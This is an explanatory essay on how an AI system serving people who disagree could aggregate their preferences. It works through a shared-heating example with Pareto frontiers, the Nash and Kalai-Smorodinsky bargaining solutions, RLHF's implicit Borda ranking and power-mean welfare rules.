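# Aggregating conflicting human preferences with Pareto frontiers and bargaining solutions

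## What does it mean to serve people who want different things?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the wishes of several people into one ranking or one decision. Elections do this with votes. An AI system faces the same task whenever it acts for people who disagree. One family of methods uses two steps drawn from economics. It first discards every outcome that could be replaced by one better for somebody and worse for nobody. It then picks one of the remaining outcomes using a rule devised for bargaining.

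A shared home assistant is about the simplest case. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. Its examples include households whose members control devices through the same assistant but prefer different temperatures. In the interviews for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a study of AI in shared homes, one participant complained, "My sister keeps changing the settings", and said that the AI no longer worked right as a result. The sister presumably had the settings she wanted. Even if the assistant understood each of them better, it would still need a way to weigh one person's wishes against the other's.

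A *party* is a person or group whose wishes the AI takes into account. Bargaining theory takes the list of parties as given, so somebody has to draw it up first, and this can be the hardest part. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) imagines a domestic robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it is not obvious how much say the toddler should have over bedtime. Visitors whose voices reach the microphone may also have a claim to be included.

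Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and their assistant can run one of three heating programmes in the evening. If they cannot agree on one, the heating stays off.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: warm all evening | 10 | 0 |
| B: warm early, cooler later | 8 | 3 |
| C: cool all evening | 0 | 7 |
| No agreement: heating off | 0 | 0 |

A pair such as (8, 3) lists Ana's utility first and Ben's second.

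### What the numbers mean

*Utility* is a number for how much a party prefers an outcome. Bargaining theory uses the version developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) summarizes. Nash assumes that a person can compare any two prospects, including uncertain ones, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He also assumes that replacing one prospect in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't change how good the lottery is, and that preferences are continuous. Together, these assumptions imply that numbers can represent the person's preferences in such a way that the value of a lottery is its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

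Ana's 8 for programme B therefore means that she is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Ben's 3 means that he would trade B for a lottery that gives him C with probability 3/7 and A otherwise, but not for one with a smaller chance of C. An AI could in principle learn both numbers by offering them such choices.

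It could not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit this way. If u represents Ana's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Nash sets the zero point by assigning zero to the outcome without cooperation for both people, as the table does, but the size of each person's unit remains arbitrary.

### The feasible set and why lotteries fill it in

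The *feasible set* is the set of all combinations of utilities that the AI can bring about. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states the classical two-person problem using only this set and one point inside it, the status quo. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) likewise reformulates the problem in terms of vectors of utilities, with one number per party, before applying a bargaining solution. Who pays the heating bill, or who gave way last night, affects the result only if it is reflected in the utilities or the status quo. Some objections to bargaining methods start from this large simplification.

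Lotteries expand Ana and Ben's feasible set from four points to a filled four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), A, B and C. If the assistant tosses a fair coin between A and B, Ana's expected utility is 9 and Ben's is 1.5, and the pair (9, 1.5) lies halfway along the straight line from A at (10, 0) to B at (8, 3). Other probabilities give the other points on that line. The same holds for any two feasible points, so the set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members.

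Lotteries fit how a language model works, even if they may seem contrived in a dispute about heating. The model's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions or answers, is ordinarily a probability distribution over possible responses. The more serious worry is that a lottery can give both people decent prospects and then leave one of them with nothing. Nash accepted this, remarking that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who gains. Anyone who judges fairness by what people end up with rather than by the chances they had has reason to disagree.

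### What the frontier rules out

One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. All three programmes dominate leaving the heating off. Less obviously, a fair coin toss between A and C is also dominated, even though it looks even-handed. The coin toss gives (5, 3.5), but if the assistant instead runs B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, the result is (6, 4), which both Ana and Ben prefer.

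The *Pareto frontier* is what remains after the AI has removed every dominated combination. On the frontier, no party can gain without a loss to another. With Ana's utility as x and Ben's as y, it consists of two straight segments:

- from A to B, y = 15 − 1.5x, for x between 8 and 10;
- from B to C, y = 7 − 0.5x, for x between 0 and 8.

Moving from A to B, Ana loses 2 and Ben gains 3. Moving from B to C, she loses another 8 and he gains only 4 more. The bend at B makes B look like a natural compromise, but we have no grounds so far for calling it the right one.

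The frontier still contains infinitely many points, including both ends. An assistant that obeyed Ana and ignored Ben completely would choose A, which is Pareto-optimal because Ben cannot have more unless Ana has less. Likewise, an assistant that obeyed only Ben would choose C, which is also Pareto-optimal. Pareto dominance ranks two outcomes only when nobody objects to the ranking, so it cannot rank outcomes Ana and Ben disagree about. It is therefore useful to know that an AI's decisions lie on the frontier, but the AI may still have served only one person.

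Choosing among points on the frontier requires an *aggregation rule*, which turns the parties' utilities into one ranking or one choice. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of axioms to derive a solution that gives every party the same share of its largest possible gain.

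### Two reference points

Both of these solutions measure gains from the *disagreement point*, the utilities the parties get if they reach no compromise. For Ana and Ben it is (0, 0). When people negotiate, circumstances often determine this point. For example, without a deal, the workers strike or the buyer walks away. With an AI system, somebody has to choose it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to reinforcement learning, describes it as a fallback for each agent that the designer must specify but usually leaves implicit.

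The choice of disagreement point can determine the outcome, even when the preferences and programmes stay the same. Suppose the thermostat is in Ana's room, so that without an agreement she sets it to warm. The disagreement point is then A, (10, 0). No other feasible point gives Ana at least 10, so there is nothing to bargain about and Ben gets nothing.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also uses the *ideal point*, which combines the best utility each party could get separately. Here it is (10, 7), because Ana's best is 10 under programme A and Ben's best is 7 under programme C. No programme or lottery achieves this point, since Ana gets 10 only under A, where Ben gets 0.

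### Why Ana's 8 is not more than Ben's 3

Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so the table can't show whether B does more for Ana than for Ben. Ben's utilities could as well be 0, 9 and 21, which describe the same choices between programmes and lotteries as 0, 3 and 7. Suppose the assistant adds the two columns. With the original numbers, B wins with a total of 11, against 10 for A and 7 for C. Tripling Ben's numbers makes C win with 21, and halving them makes A win with 10, against 9.5 for B. Ben's preferences are the same in all three cases. The frontier also contains the same programmes and lotteries each time, because dominance compares each party's utility from one option only with that party's utility from another.

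More data of the same kind would not help, since every rescaling predicts the same behaviour. Comparing Ana's gain with Ben's loss requires a further assumption. People make such assumptions every day, as when a parent judges which child is more upset. A common method is to put everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) bound utilities this way in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* when they study how much welfare an AI can lose by learning from incomplete feedback. If the scale runs from each person's worst outcome to their best, it makes Ana's warm evening worth exactly as much as Ben's cool one. This may be a sensible convention, but it is a moral judgement about how much each person's satisfaction counts, which could not have come from measuring Ana or Ben.

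The same judgement can be expressed as a set of weights. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant with several users as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. It takes the weights as given.

### How current training already aggregates

Most people use language models whose developers did none of this explicitly. A standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has two stages. In the first, human annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a single score. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Equal scores mean a probability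 of 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. In the second stage, developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Fitting a reward model to annotators' judgements is a reasonable way to estimate what they think when they agree, but it compresses conflicting judgements into one score and treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting the model to conflicting judgements is itself a way of aggregating preferences. They show that under idealised conditions it ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does, an eighteenth-century voting method that scores each option by how often it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. The rule may be defensible, but developers adopted it as a by-product of a statistical technique rather than by deciding how to treat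 people who disagree.

This can give odd results for Ana and Ben. Ana ranks the programmes A, B, C, and Ben ranks them C, B, A. If each of them labels every pair once, every comparison splits one to one, and the reward model gives all three programmes the same score. The scores don't show that choosing B over A would hurt Ana only a little and help Ben a fair amount. Because the scores are equal, the second stage leaves the model unchanged, and the assistant goes on choosing as it did before it received any feedback. If Ana instead labels three times as many pairs as Ben, A gets the highest score.

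Like the reward, the standard chat format assumes a single user. Yang and colleagues note that it has only one user role, so requests from Ana and Ben reach the model as text from the same speaker. They tested 26 language models and found that nearly all of them followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted; GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Their tests fixed in advance whose instructions took priority, so the results show how well the models follow a stated rule, not how well the models would find a compromise without one.

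### Three things named after Nash

John Nash's name is attached to three ideas that are easy to confuse in this area.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, the aggregation rule already mentioned, takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one point on the frontier.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a prediction about people who each choose for themselves. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines it as a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Such a combination can be bad for everyone. In Baumann's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1), which (3, 3) dominates. The Nash bargaining solution,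 by contrast, is never a dominated point.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training language models that is named after the Nash equilibrium rather than the Nash bargaining solution. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then play a game in which each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to its opponent's. The aim is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classifies the method under two-player games and puts bargaining and welfare objectives in a separate group that involves no game.

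The method does respond to disagreement. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people in nearly equal numbers. Ordinary RLHF would always give them the same answer, while the equilibrium gives each of three answers about a third of the time. But the method works on pooled votes, with no disagreement point and no record of how strongly anyone feels. For Ana and Ben, every programme beats every other exactly half the time, so every policy is an equilibrium, including the one that always runs A. In practice, developers add a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. In this case the unique equilibrium is the reference policy itself, so the assistant does whatever it did before it asked Ana and Ben.

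## How do the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions choose a compromise?

Bargaining theorists usually justify a compromise by listing properties, called *axioms*, that any acceptable rule should have, and then working out which rules have all of them. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) solutions share three axioms and differ on a fourth. For Ana and Ben, that difference changes her utility by more than one unit and his by more than half a unit.

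### Nash's four axioms

A *solution* here is a rule that picks one point for every bargaining problem, meaning every feasible set together with its disagreement point. Nash assumes that the feasible set is convex, that it is bounded and includes its own edge, and that both parties could gain from a deal. The usual statement of his theorem has four axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
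- *Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
- *Independence of the units of utility*: changing the zero or the unit of somebody's scale changes the numbers that describe the solution, but not the outcome itself.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the old solution, and the disagreement point stays the same, then the old solution is also the new one.

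Nash numbers only three conditions, because his definition of utility already implies the independence of units. Roth (1979) lists it separately in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*. For Nash, symmetry expresses equal bargaining skill. Someone who thinks that Ana should count for more than Ben can drop it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between agents who cannot communicate, explains that the other axioms then allow only weighted Nash rules, provided that every party must also gain something. These rules raise each party's gain to the power of that party's weight and maximise the product of the results.

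With symmetry in place, only one rule is left. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the solution is the feasible point (x, y), with neither party below its disagreement utility, that maximises

(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

For Ana and Ben the disagreement point is (0, 0), so the Nash solution maximises the product xy. Between B and C the frontier is y = 7 − 0.5x, and the product x(7 − 0.5x) peaks at 24.5, where x = 7 and y = 3.5. The product is 24 at B and falls from B to A, so the Nash solution is (7, 3.5). The assistant achieves it by running B with probability 7/8 and C with probability 1/8.

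### Why only the product rule satisfies them

The product rule has all four properties. If another outcome gave both parties more, its product would be larger, so the outcome with the largest product can't be dominated in this way. Convexity makes that outcome unique, so in a symmetric problem it must lie on the diagonal. Rescaling one party's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Removing other outcomes doesn't change that either.

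The surprising half of the theorem is that no other rule satisfies the axioms. The proof starts with any solution that satisfies them. Because units don't matter, we can set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and choose the scales so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). For Ana and Ben, this means dividing her utilities by 7 and his by 3.5. A becomes about (1.43, 0), B about (1.14, 0.86), and C (0, 2).

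No feasible point can now lie above the line x + y = 2. Suppose one did, and call it (a, b). By convexity, the AI could run a lottery that gives (a, b) with a small probability t and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of the expected utilities would be

(1 + t(a − 1))(1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

When t is small enough, the last term is negligible compared with the middle one, which is positive because a + b exceeds 2. The lottery's product would then exceed 1, contradicting the assumption that 1 is the maximum. In the example, B and C lie on the line and A lies below it.

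The next step is to enclose the feasible set in a larger set that is symmetric about the diagonal and has its upper edge on the line x + y = 2. Nash uses a square, but for Ana and Ben the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is enough. In this larger problem, symmetry puts the solution on the diagonal and Pareto optimality puts it on the line, so the solution is (1, 1). The feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by IIA its solution is also (1, 1). Converting back to the original units gives (7, 3.5).

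In the original units, the triangle's outer corners are (14, 0) and (0, 7). The proof starts from an imaginary problem in which Ana could get as much as 14, and divides that problem evenly, but in reality she can't get more than 10. Anyone who thinks her lower maximum should affect the compromise has to reject IIA, since it is the only axiom that lets the proof apply the triangle's answer to the real options.

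### How a better set of options can hurt

Suppose new radiators made a fourth programme possible, D, worth 6.5 to Ana and 7 to Ben. For any given utility for Ben, Ana can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves from (7, 3.5) to (6.5, 7), which leaves Ana worse off.

Kalai and Smorodinsky raised this objection with a pair of abstract problems, which the lecture-style notes *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) reproduce. In the smaller problem, the frontier runs from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), and the Nash solution is the corner at (0.75, 0.75). In the larger problem, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). The party on the vertical axis can now have more at almost every level of the other's utility, but the Nash solution is (1, 0.7), so this party's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7. *Stability, Fairness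 and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives a similar example in which the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65).

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced IIA with *individual monotonicity*. Suppose the feasible set changes while the disagreement point and Ben's maximum utility stay the same. If, for every utility level Ben might get, the most Ana can get is at least as high as before, the solution must give Ana at least as much as before. The same holds with the names reversed. Roth points out that a weaker version suffices for the two-party theorem, requiring only that neither party ends up with less when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. Programme D leaves the ideal point at (10, 7), so the Nash solution fails even this weaker test.

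Together with the three shared axioms, monotonicity again leaves exactly one solution for two parties. To find it, draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and follow it to the last feasible point. Everywhere on this line, the two parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gains:

(x − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂),

where (b₁, b₂) is the ideal point. In computing the ideal point, Roth counts only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, which makes no difference for Ana and Ben. Their line is y = 0.7x. It meets the frontier where 0.7x = 7 − 0.5x, so x is about 5.83 and y about 4.08, and each of them gets 58.3% of the maximum. If programme D became available, the KS solution would move to about (7.41, 5.19), and both would gain.

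The proof resembles Nash's, except that it begins with a smaller symmetric problem instead of a larger one. We rescale the utilities so that the ideal point is (1, 1) and the KS point is about (0.583, 0.583). We then keep only the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.583, 0.583) and (0, 1), all of which Ana and Ben can reach. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, its solution is (0.583, 0.583). Restoring the other options enlarges the set without moving the ideal point, so neither party is allowed to lose. Because the point is on the full set's frontier, neither can gain without the other losing, so the solution remains (0.583, 0.583).

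### Four answers for Ana and Ben

For comparison, the utilitarian rule with equal weights picks B, which has the largest sum, 11. The egalitarian rule picks the point where the line y = x meets the frontier. Solving x = 7 − 0.5x gives about 4.67 for each.

| Rule | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Share of each maximum (Ana, Ben) | What the assistant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, equal weights | 8 | 3 | 80%, 42.9% | B |
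| Nash | 7 | 3.5 | 70%, 50% | B 87.5%, C 12.5% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.83 | 4.08 | 58.3%, 58.3% | B 72.9%, C 27.1% |
| Egalitarian | 4.67 | 4.67 | 46.7%, 66.7% | B 58.3%, C 41.7% |

None of the rules ever uses A. They differ only in how often Ben gets his cool evening, from never to five evenings in twelve.

The utilitarian and egalitarian answers depend on the units. If we triple Ben's numbers, the utilitarian rule switches to C, as before. The egalitarian rule moves in the opposite direction, giving Ana and Ben about 8.18 each, but Ben's 8.18 is only 2.73 on his old scale. Tripling Ben's numbers doesn't change which lotteries the Nash and KS solutions select.

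A coin toss between A and C would give Ana and Ben (5, 3.5), half of each one's maximum. The Nash solution leaves Ben at exactly 3.5, so Ana gets the whole benefit of having programme B as a compromise. The KS solution raises both of them from 50% to 58.3% of their maximum, which seems to me the best concrete reason to prefer KS in this example. Supporters of Nash can reply that, from the KS point, Ana could increase her gain by 1.4% for every 1% that Ben gave up. The two percentages become equal at the Nash solution.

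### Should an option that nobody uses matter?

Suppose the boiler can no longer keep the flat warm all evening, so programme A is no longer available. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian solutions stay the same. The KS solution changes because Ana's maximum drops from 10 to 8. The new line is y = 0.875x, and it meets the frontier at about (5.09, 4.45), or 63.6% of each maximum. Ana loses 0.74 and Ben gains 0.37, even though the assistant would not have run A anyway.

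Nash argues that removing options that would not have been chosen should not change the bargain. If two rational people would accept a certain bargain when every option is open, they should also be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue some of the other options. That agreement leaves them in the same position as if those options had never existed, so they should still accept the same bargain.

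A more practical argument against the KS solution is that an AI system's list of options depends partly on who wrote the list. Under the KS solution, adding an extreme option that only Ana likes increases her share, even if the AI will never choose that option. A language model can produce a very wide range of responses, and one party's favourite may well be unacceptable to everybody else. It is uncomfortable for the compromise to depend on exactly how extreme that favourite is.

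Critics of IIA reply that losing an option can change the balance of bargaining power, which *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) presents as a long-standing criticism of Nash's axiom. Before A disappears, (7, 3.5) gives Ana 70% of her maximum and Ben 50% of his. Afterwards, it gives Ana 87.5% of her new, lower maximum while Ben still has 50% of his, so he could reasonably say that she is no longer giving up very much.

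Kapeller and Steinerberger describe a case where the Nash solution looks harsher than KS. The frontier is y = 1 − x/2, with x at most 1, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5), which gives one party all of its possible gain and the other party half. The KS solution, about (0.733, 0.633), gives each party two thirds. They also imagine that either party can take small disputes to a court whose random decisions shift the disagreement point slightly. Under the Nash solution, the disadvantaged party's average gain from going to court is proportional to the shift. Under KS, it is proportional to the square of the shift, so it is much smaller when the shift is small. This is a reasonable argument for KS in a divorce, which is their example, but a weaker one where an AI's users cannot shift the disagreement point.

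The Nash and KS solutions partly agree on IIA. Treutlein reports that Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch's axioms for KS include a restricted form of IIA, under which removing unchosen options doesn't change the outcome as long as everyone's maximum gain falls in the same proportion. The remaining disagreement is over whether the most a party could have gained should affect what it gets.

Monotonicity also protects people less than its name suggests. Adding A enlarges the feasible set, but it lowers Ben's utility under the KS solution from 4.45 to 4.08. The axiom permits this because Ana's maximum has changed. Of the four rules, only the egalitarian one never makes anyone worse off when the feasible set grows, because a larger set either moves its solution further along the line y = x or leaves it unchanged. That protection requires utility units that we can compare between people.

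### What happens if the parties actually bargain?

We can test the claim about bargaining power by writing down a bargaining procedure and checking whether A affects it. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Treutlein summarises, the parties take turns making offers, and the other party accepts or refuses. In one version, each refusal carries a small risk that talks break down and both get their disagreement utilities.

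Suppose this risk is 10% for Ana and Ben. Each offers the other just enough that waiting for another turn isn't worthwhile. On her turn, Ana proposes about (7.37, 3.32). Ben would propose about (6.63, 3.68) on his turn, but he accepts her offer because 3.32 is about 90% of 3.68. Likewise, Ana would accept his offer because 6.63 is about 90% of 7.37. This is the model's only *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a combination of plans in which neither party could do better by changing only their own plan at any stage of the talks.

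The two offers have the same product, about 24.4, because moving from one to the other multiplies one party's gain by 0.9 and divides the other's by 0.9. They lie on either side of the point where the product is largest. If the risk falls to 1%, Ana's offer becomes about (7.04, 3.48) and Ben's about (6.96, 3.52). As the risk approaches zero, both offers approach (7, 3.5). Treutlein credits Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) with the general result that the limit is the Nash solution.

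Programme A plays no role in these calculations. Ana can't gain by threatening to hold out for it, because Ben knows she would settle for much less in the next round. At least in this procedure, losing A doesn't weaken her position, so the criticism of IIA fails. Other procedures have other results. For example, the economist Hervé Moulin designed an auction for the right to make the first proposal, and its outcome is the KS solution.

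Research of this kind belongs to the *Nash program*, which *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes as an attempt to bridge cooperative and non-cooperative game theory. Such research can support a solution as a prediction of what bargainers would do. But an AI that decides on people's behalf is more like an arbitrator, who need not reproduce the result they would reach by bargaining. Roth notes that Howard Raiffa had already studied the KS solution in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle a dispute. I would lean towards Nash where the list of options is arbitrary, and towards KS where everybody accepts that each party's best outcome was a real opportunity.

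### Three or more parties

The Nash solution extends to any number of parties by maximizing the product of their gains, but the KS solution can fail to be Pareto optimal when there are three or more parties.

Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben, and the three can watch one of two films. The first is worth 0 to Ana, the second is worth 0 to Ben, and each is worth 1 to everyone else. Watching nothing is worth 0 to everybody. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so the KS solution must give all three the same utility. But any lottery between the films gives Cara as much utility as Ana and Ben combined, so the three utilities can be equal only if they are all zero. The KS solution is therefore to watch nothing, even though both films dominate that outcome.

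Roth used this case to prove that, with three or more parties, no solution can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and even the weaker form of monotonicity at once. Any Pareto-optimal lottery between the films gives Cara 1. If the feasible set grows to include every combination in which each person gets between 0 and 1 and the total is at most 2, the problem becomes symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal solution gives everybody 2/3. Cara drops from 1 to 2/3 even though the feasible set has only grown and the ideal point is still (1, 1, 1).

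Letting the AI make outcomes worse for one person at will would help only a little. It could then give everybody 0.5 by tossing a coin between the films and spoiling half of Cara's enjoyment. No alternative would make all three better off, but Cara would have lost half her utility without benefiting anyone.

Imai (1983) proposed a better repair in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) explain how it works in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a paper on fairness between groups in machine learning. The method first maximises the smallest share that any party gets of its largest possible gain. If several outcomes tie, it picks the one with the largest second-smallest share, and so on. In the film example, this leads to a fair coin toss with expected utilities (0.5, 0.5, 1), so Cara's utility does not have to be reduced.

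Imai showed that this rule is the only one that satisfies a modified list of axioms, including IIA for changes that leave the ideal point unchanged and monotonicity only on what he calls comparable domains. Roth's theorem makes some restriction on monotonicity unavoidable. Imai's rule also takes Cara from 1 to 2/3 when the film problem grows into Roth's symmetric problem. With three or more parties, KS supporters therefore have to give up part of monotonicity, the property they used to criticise Nash.

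The Nash solution also chooses the coin toss here, and there is another argument for it when there are several parties. If the group has agreed on the Nash solution, and Ana and Ben then use the same rule to renegotiate everything except Cara's utility, they reach the same outcome. Treutlein finds this property, *multilateral stability*, very appealing. He cites Terje Lensberg's proof that it can replace IIA, because only the Nash solution satisfies it together with Pareto optimality, independence of units and equal treatment of the parties. When an AI serves a large group, some members can therefore renegotiate their part of a settlement without disturbing the rest. The KS solution doesn't have this property in general, since fixing Cara's utility can change the most that Ana and Ben could get.

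### When the AI cannot use lotteries

All of these results assume a convex feasible set. Ana and Ben's set is convex only because the assistant can choose at random. If they refuse random choice, the set contains only the three heating programmes and the disagreement point.

The line from the disagreement point to the ideal point then passes through none of the programmes, so the original KS construction can only select leaving the heating off. A natural substitute is to maximise the smaller of the two shares. This selects B, which gives Ben 42.9% of his maximum, while A and C each leave somebody with nothing. The Nash product, the smallest gain and the sum are also largest at B. All four rules now choose the same programme, so in this example they differed only in how they used lotteries.

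In other cases, the axioms no longer determine a unique answer if lotteries are barred. If the only possible deals were (8, 3) and (3, 8), both would have a product of 24 and a smaller gain of 3. A symmetric rule could not choose between them, because either choice would favour one person. With lotteries, a coin toss between the two deals gives each person an expected gain of 5.5.

Some AI systems don't need lotteries. Han and colleagues treat groups of people as parties bargaining over a single prediction model, and count the model's errors on each group as negative utility for that group. They show that, under certain conditions, choosing at random between models achieves no Pareto-optimal outcome that a single model can't. One sufficient condition is that the measure of error is a convex function of the model's parameters, and that the set of allowed parameters is convex, bounded and includes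 its boundary. Linear regression meets this condition under standard assumptions. Large neural networks generally don't, so a lottery between two of them may offer compromises that no single network can match.

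## Which outcomes does each rule treat as equally good?

The formulas behind the Nash and KS solutions pick a best outcome and also rank the others, some of them as equal. An *indifference class* is a set of outcomes that a rule ranks as equally good. These classes describe a rule's ethics more exactly than its name does, because they show how much one person may lose so that another can gain.

Take programme A, programme B, and the earlier lottery between B and C that gives Ana and Ben (6, 4).

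| Score | A: (10, 0) | B: (8, 3) | Lottery: (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Product of gains | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Smallest share of a party's maximum gain | 0% | 42.9% | 57.1% |

The sum treats A and the lottery as equally good, even though Ben gets nothing under A. The product treats the lottery and B as equally good and ranks both far above A. The smallest share, which the KS solution maximises when there are two parties, is different for each of the three outcomes.

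On a graph with Ana's utility along the bottom and Ben's up the side, the sum's indifference classes are parallel straight lines, each containing the points with the same total. The product's classes are hyperbolas, which approach the axes without touching them. The smallest share's classes are right angles with corners on the line y = 0.7x, one arm running straight up and the other to the right. B is on the same horizontal arm as (5, 3), because Ana's share is already larger than Ben's and three more units for her don't raise the smaller share. Imai's version of the rule breaks this tie in favour of B because B's second-smallest share is larger.

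Similarly, the product gives A, C and leaving the heating off the same score of zero, although both programmes dominate leaving it off. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) avoids this problem by defining the Nash ranking only for outcomes that give everybody more than the status quo.

### The rate of exchange between people

The slope of an indifference curve gives the rate at which losses to Ana exactly offset small gains for Ben. Under the sum, one unit for Ben is always worth one unit for Ana. Under the product, it is worth x/y units, which at B is 8/3, or about 2.67. This rate holds only for very small changes, because it falls as Ana's utility falls and Ben's rises. At (6, 4) it is 1.5. Over the whole move from B to (6, 4), Ana loses 2 and Ben gains 1, and the product is 24 at both points.

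These rates explain the choices in the previous section. Between B and C, Ana loses 2 units for each unit Ben gains. Under the product, the assistant moves from B towards C until (7, 3.5), where a unit for Ben is no longer worth more than 2 of Ana's. Under the sum, a unit for Ben is never worth more than 1 of Ana's, so the assistant stays at B. It doesn't move towards A either, because Ana would gain only two thirds of a unit for each unit Ben lost.

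Ranking outcomes by the smallest share gives no finite rate of trade-off between Ana and Ben at B, because any gain for Ben outweighs any loss to Ana that still leaves her with the larger share.

Because its classes are curved, the product can rank a lottery above each of its possible results. It ranks B and (6, 4) as equal, but it ranks a fair coin toss between them, which gives expected utilities of (7, 3.5), above both. Someone who maximises expected utility never has such a preference, and the economist John Harsanyi's argument for the sum depends on holding groups to the same standard.

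### A family of rules from the sum to the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the *power means*. For positive gains x and y, the power mean is

((xᵖ + yᵖ)/2)^(1/p),

where p is a number no greater than 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As p approaches 0, it approaches the square root of xy, which ranks them as the product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smaller of the two gains. The rate of exchange is (x/y)^(1 − p), so when Ana has the larger gain, lowering p makes each unit for Ben worth more.

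| p | Score of B | Score of (6, 4) | Value of a unit for Ben at B, in Ana's units | Best point on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 5.5 | 5 | 1 | (8, 3) |
| 0 (product) | 4.90 | 4.90 | 2.67 | (7, 3.5) |
| −1 | 4.36 | 4.80 | 7.11 | (5.80, 4.10) |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 3 | 4 | no limit | (4.67, 4.67) |

The assistant runs B for every p from 1 down to about 0.29, because B is at a bend in the frontier. The best point for p = −1 is close to the KS solution only because of the units we happened to use. If we triple Ben's numbers, the best point for p = −1 moves to about (7.71, 3.15) on the old scale, while the KS solution stays where it was.

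*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies this family to RLHF when a language model has several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or serves several groups. It gives each objective a weight and defines a target set of all reward combinations whose weighted power mean reaches a chosen level. All combinations on the edge of this set count as equally good. Nearly all the earlier methods the paper reviews use p = 1, so they trade one objective for another at the same rate however badly the model does on one of them.

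### Which changes of scale leave the choice alone

A rule can also make the same decision from different sets of numbers. Tripling Ben's numbers switches the sum's choice from B to C but leaves the Nash and KS lotteries unchanged. It also preserves which outcomes the product treats as equally good. For example, B becomes (8, 9) and the lottery becomes (6, 12), so both now score 72. The rate of exchange at B becomes 8/9, but one of Ben's new units is a third of an old one, so the terms are the same as before. Under the sum, A and the lottery are no longer tied, because A still scores 10 while the lottery now scores 18.

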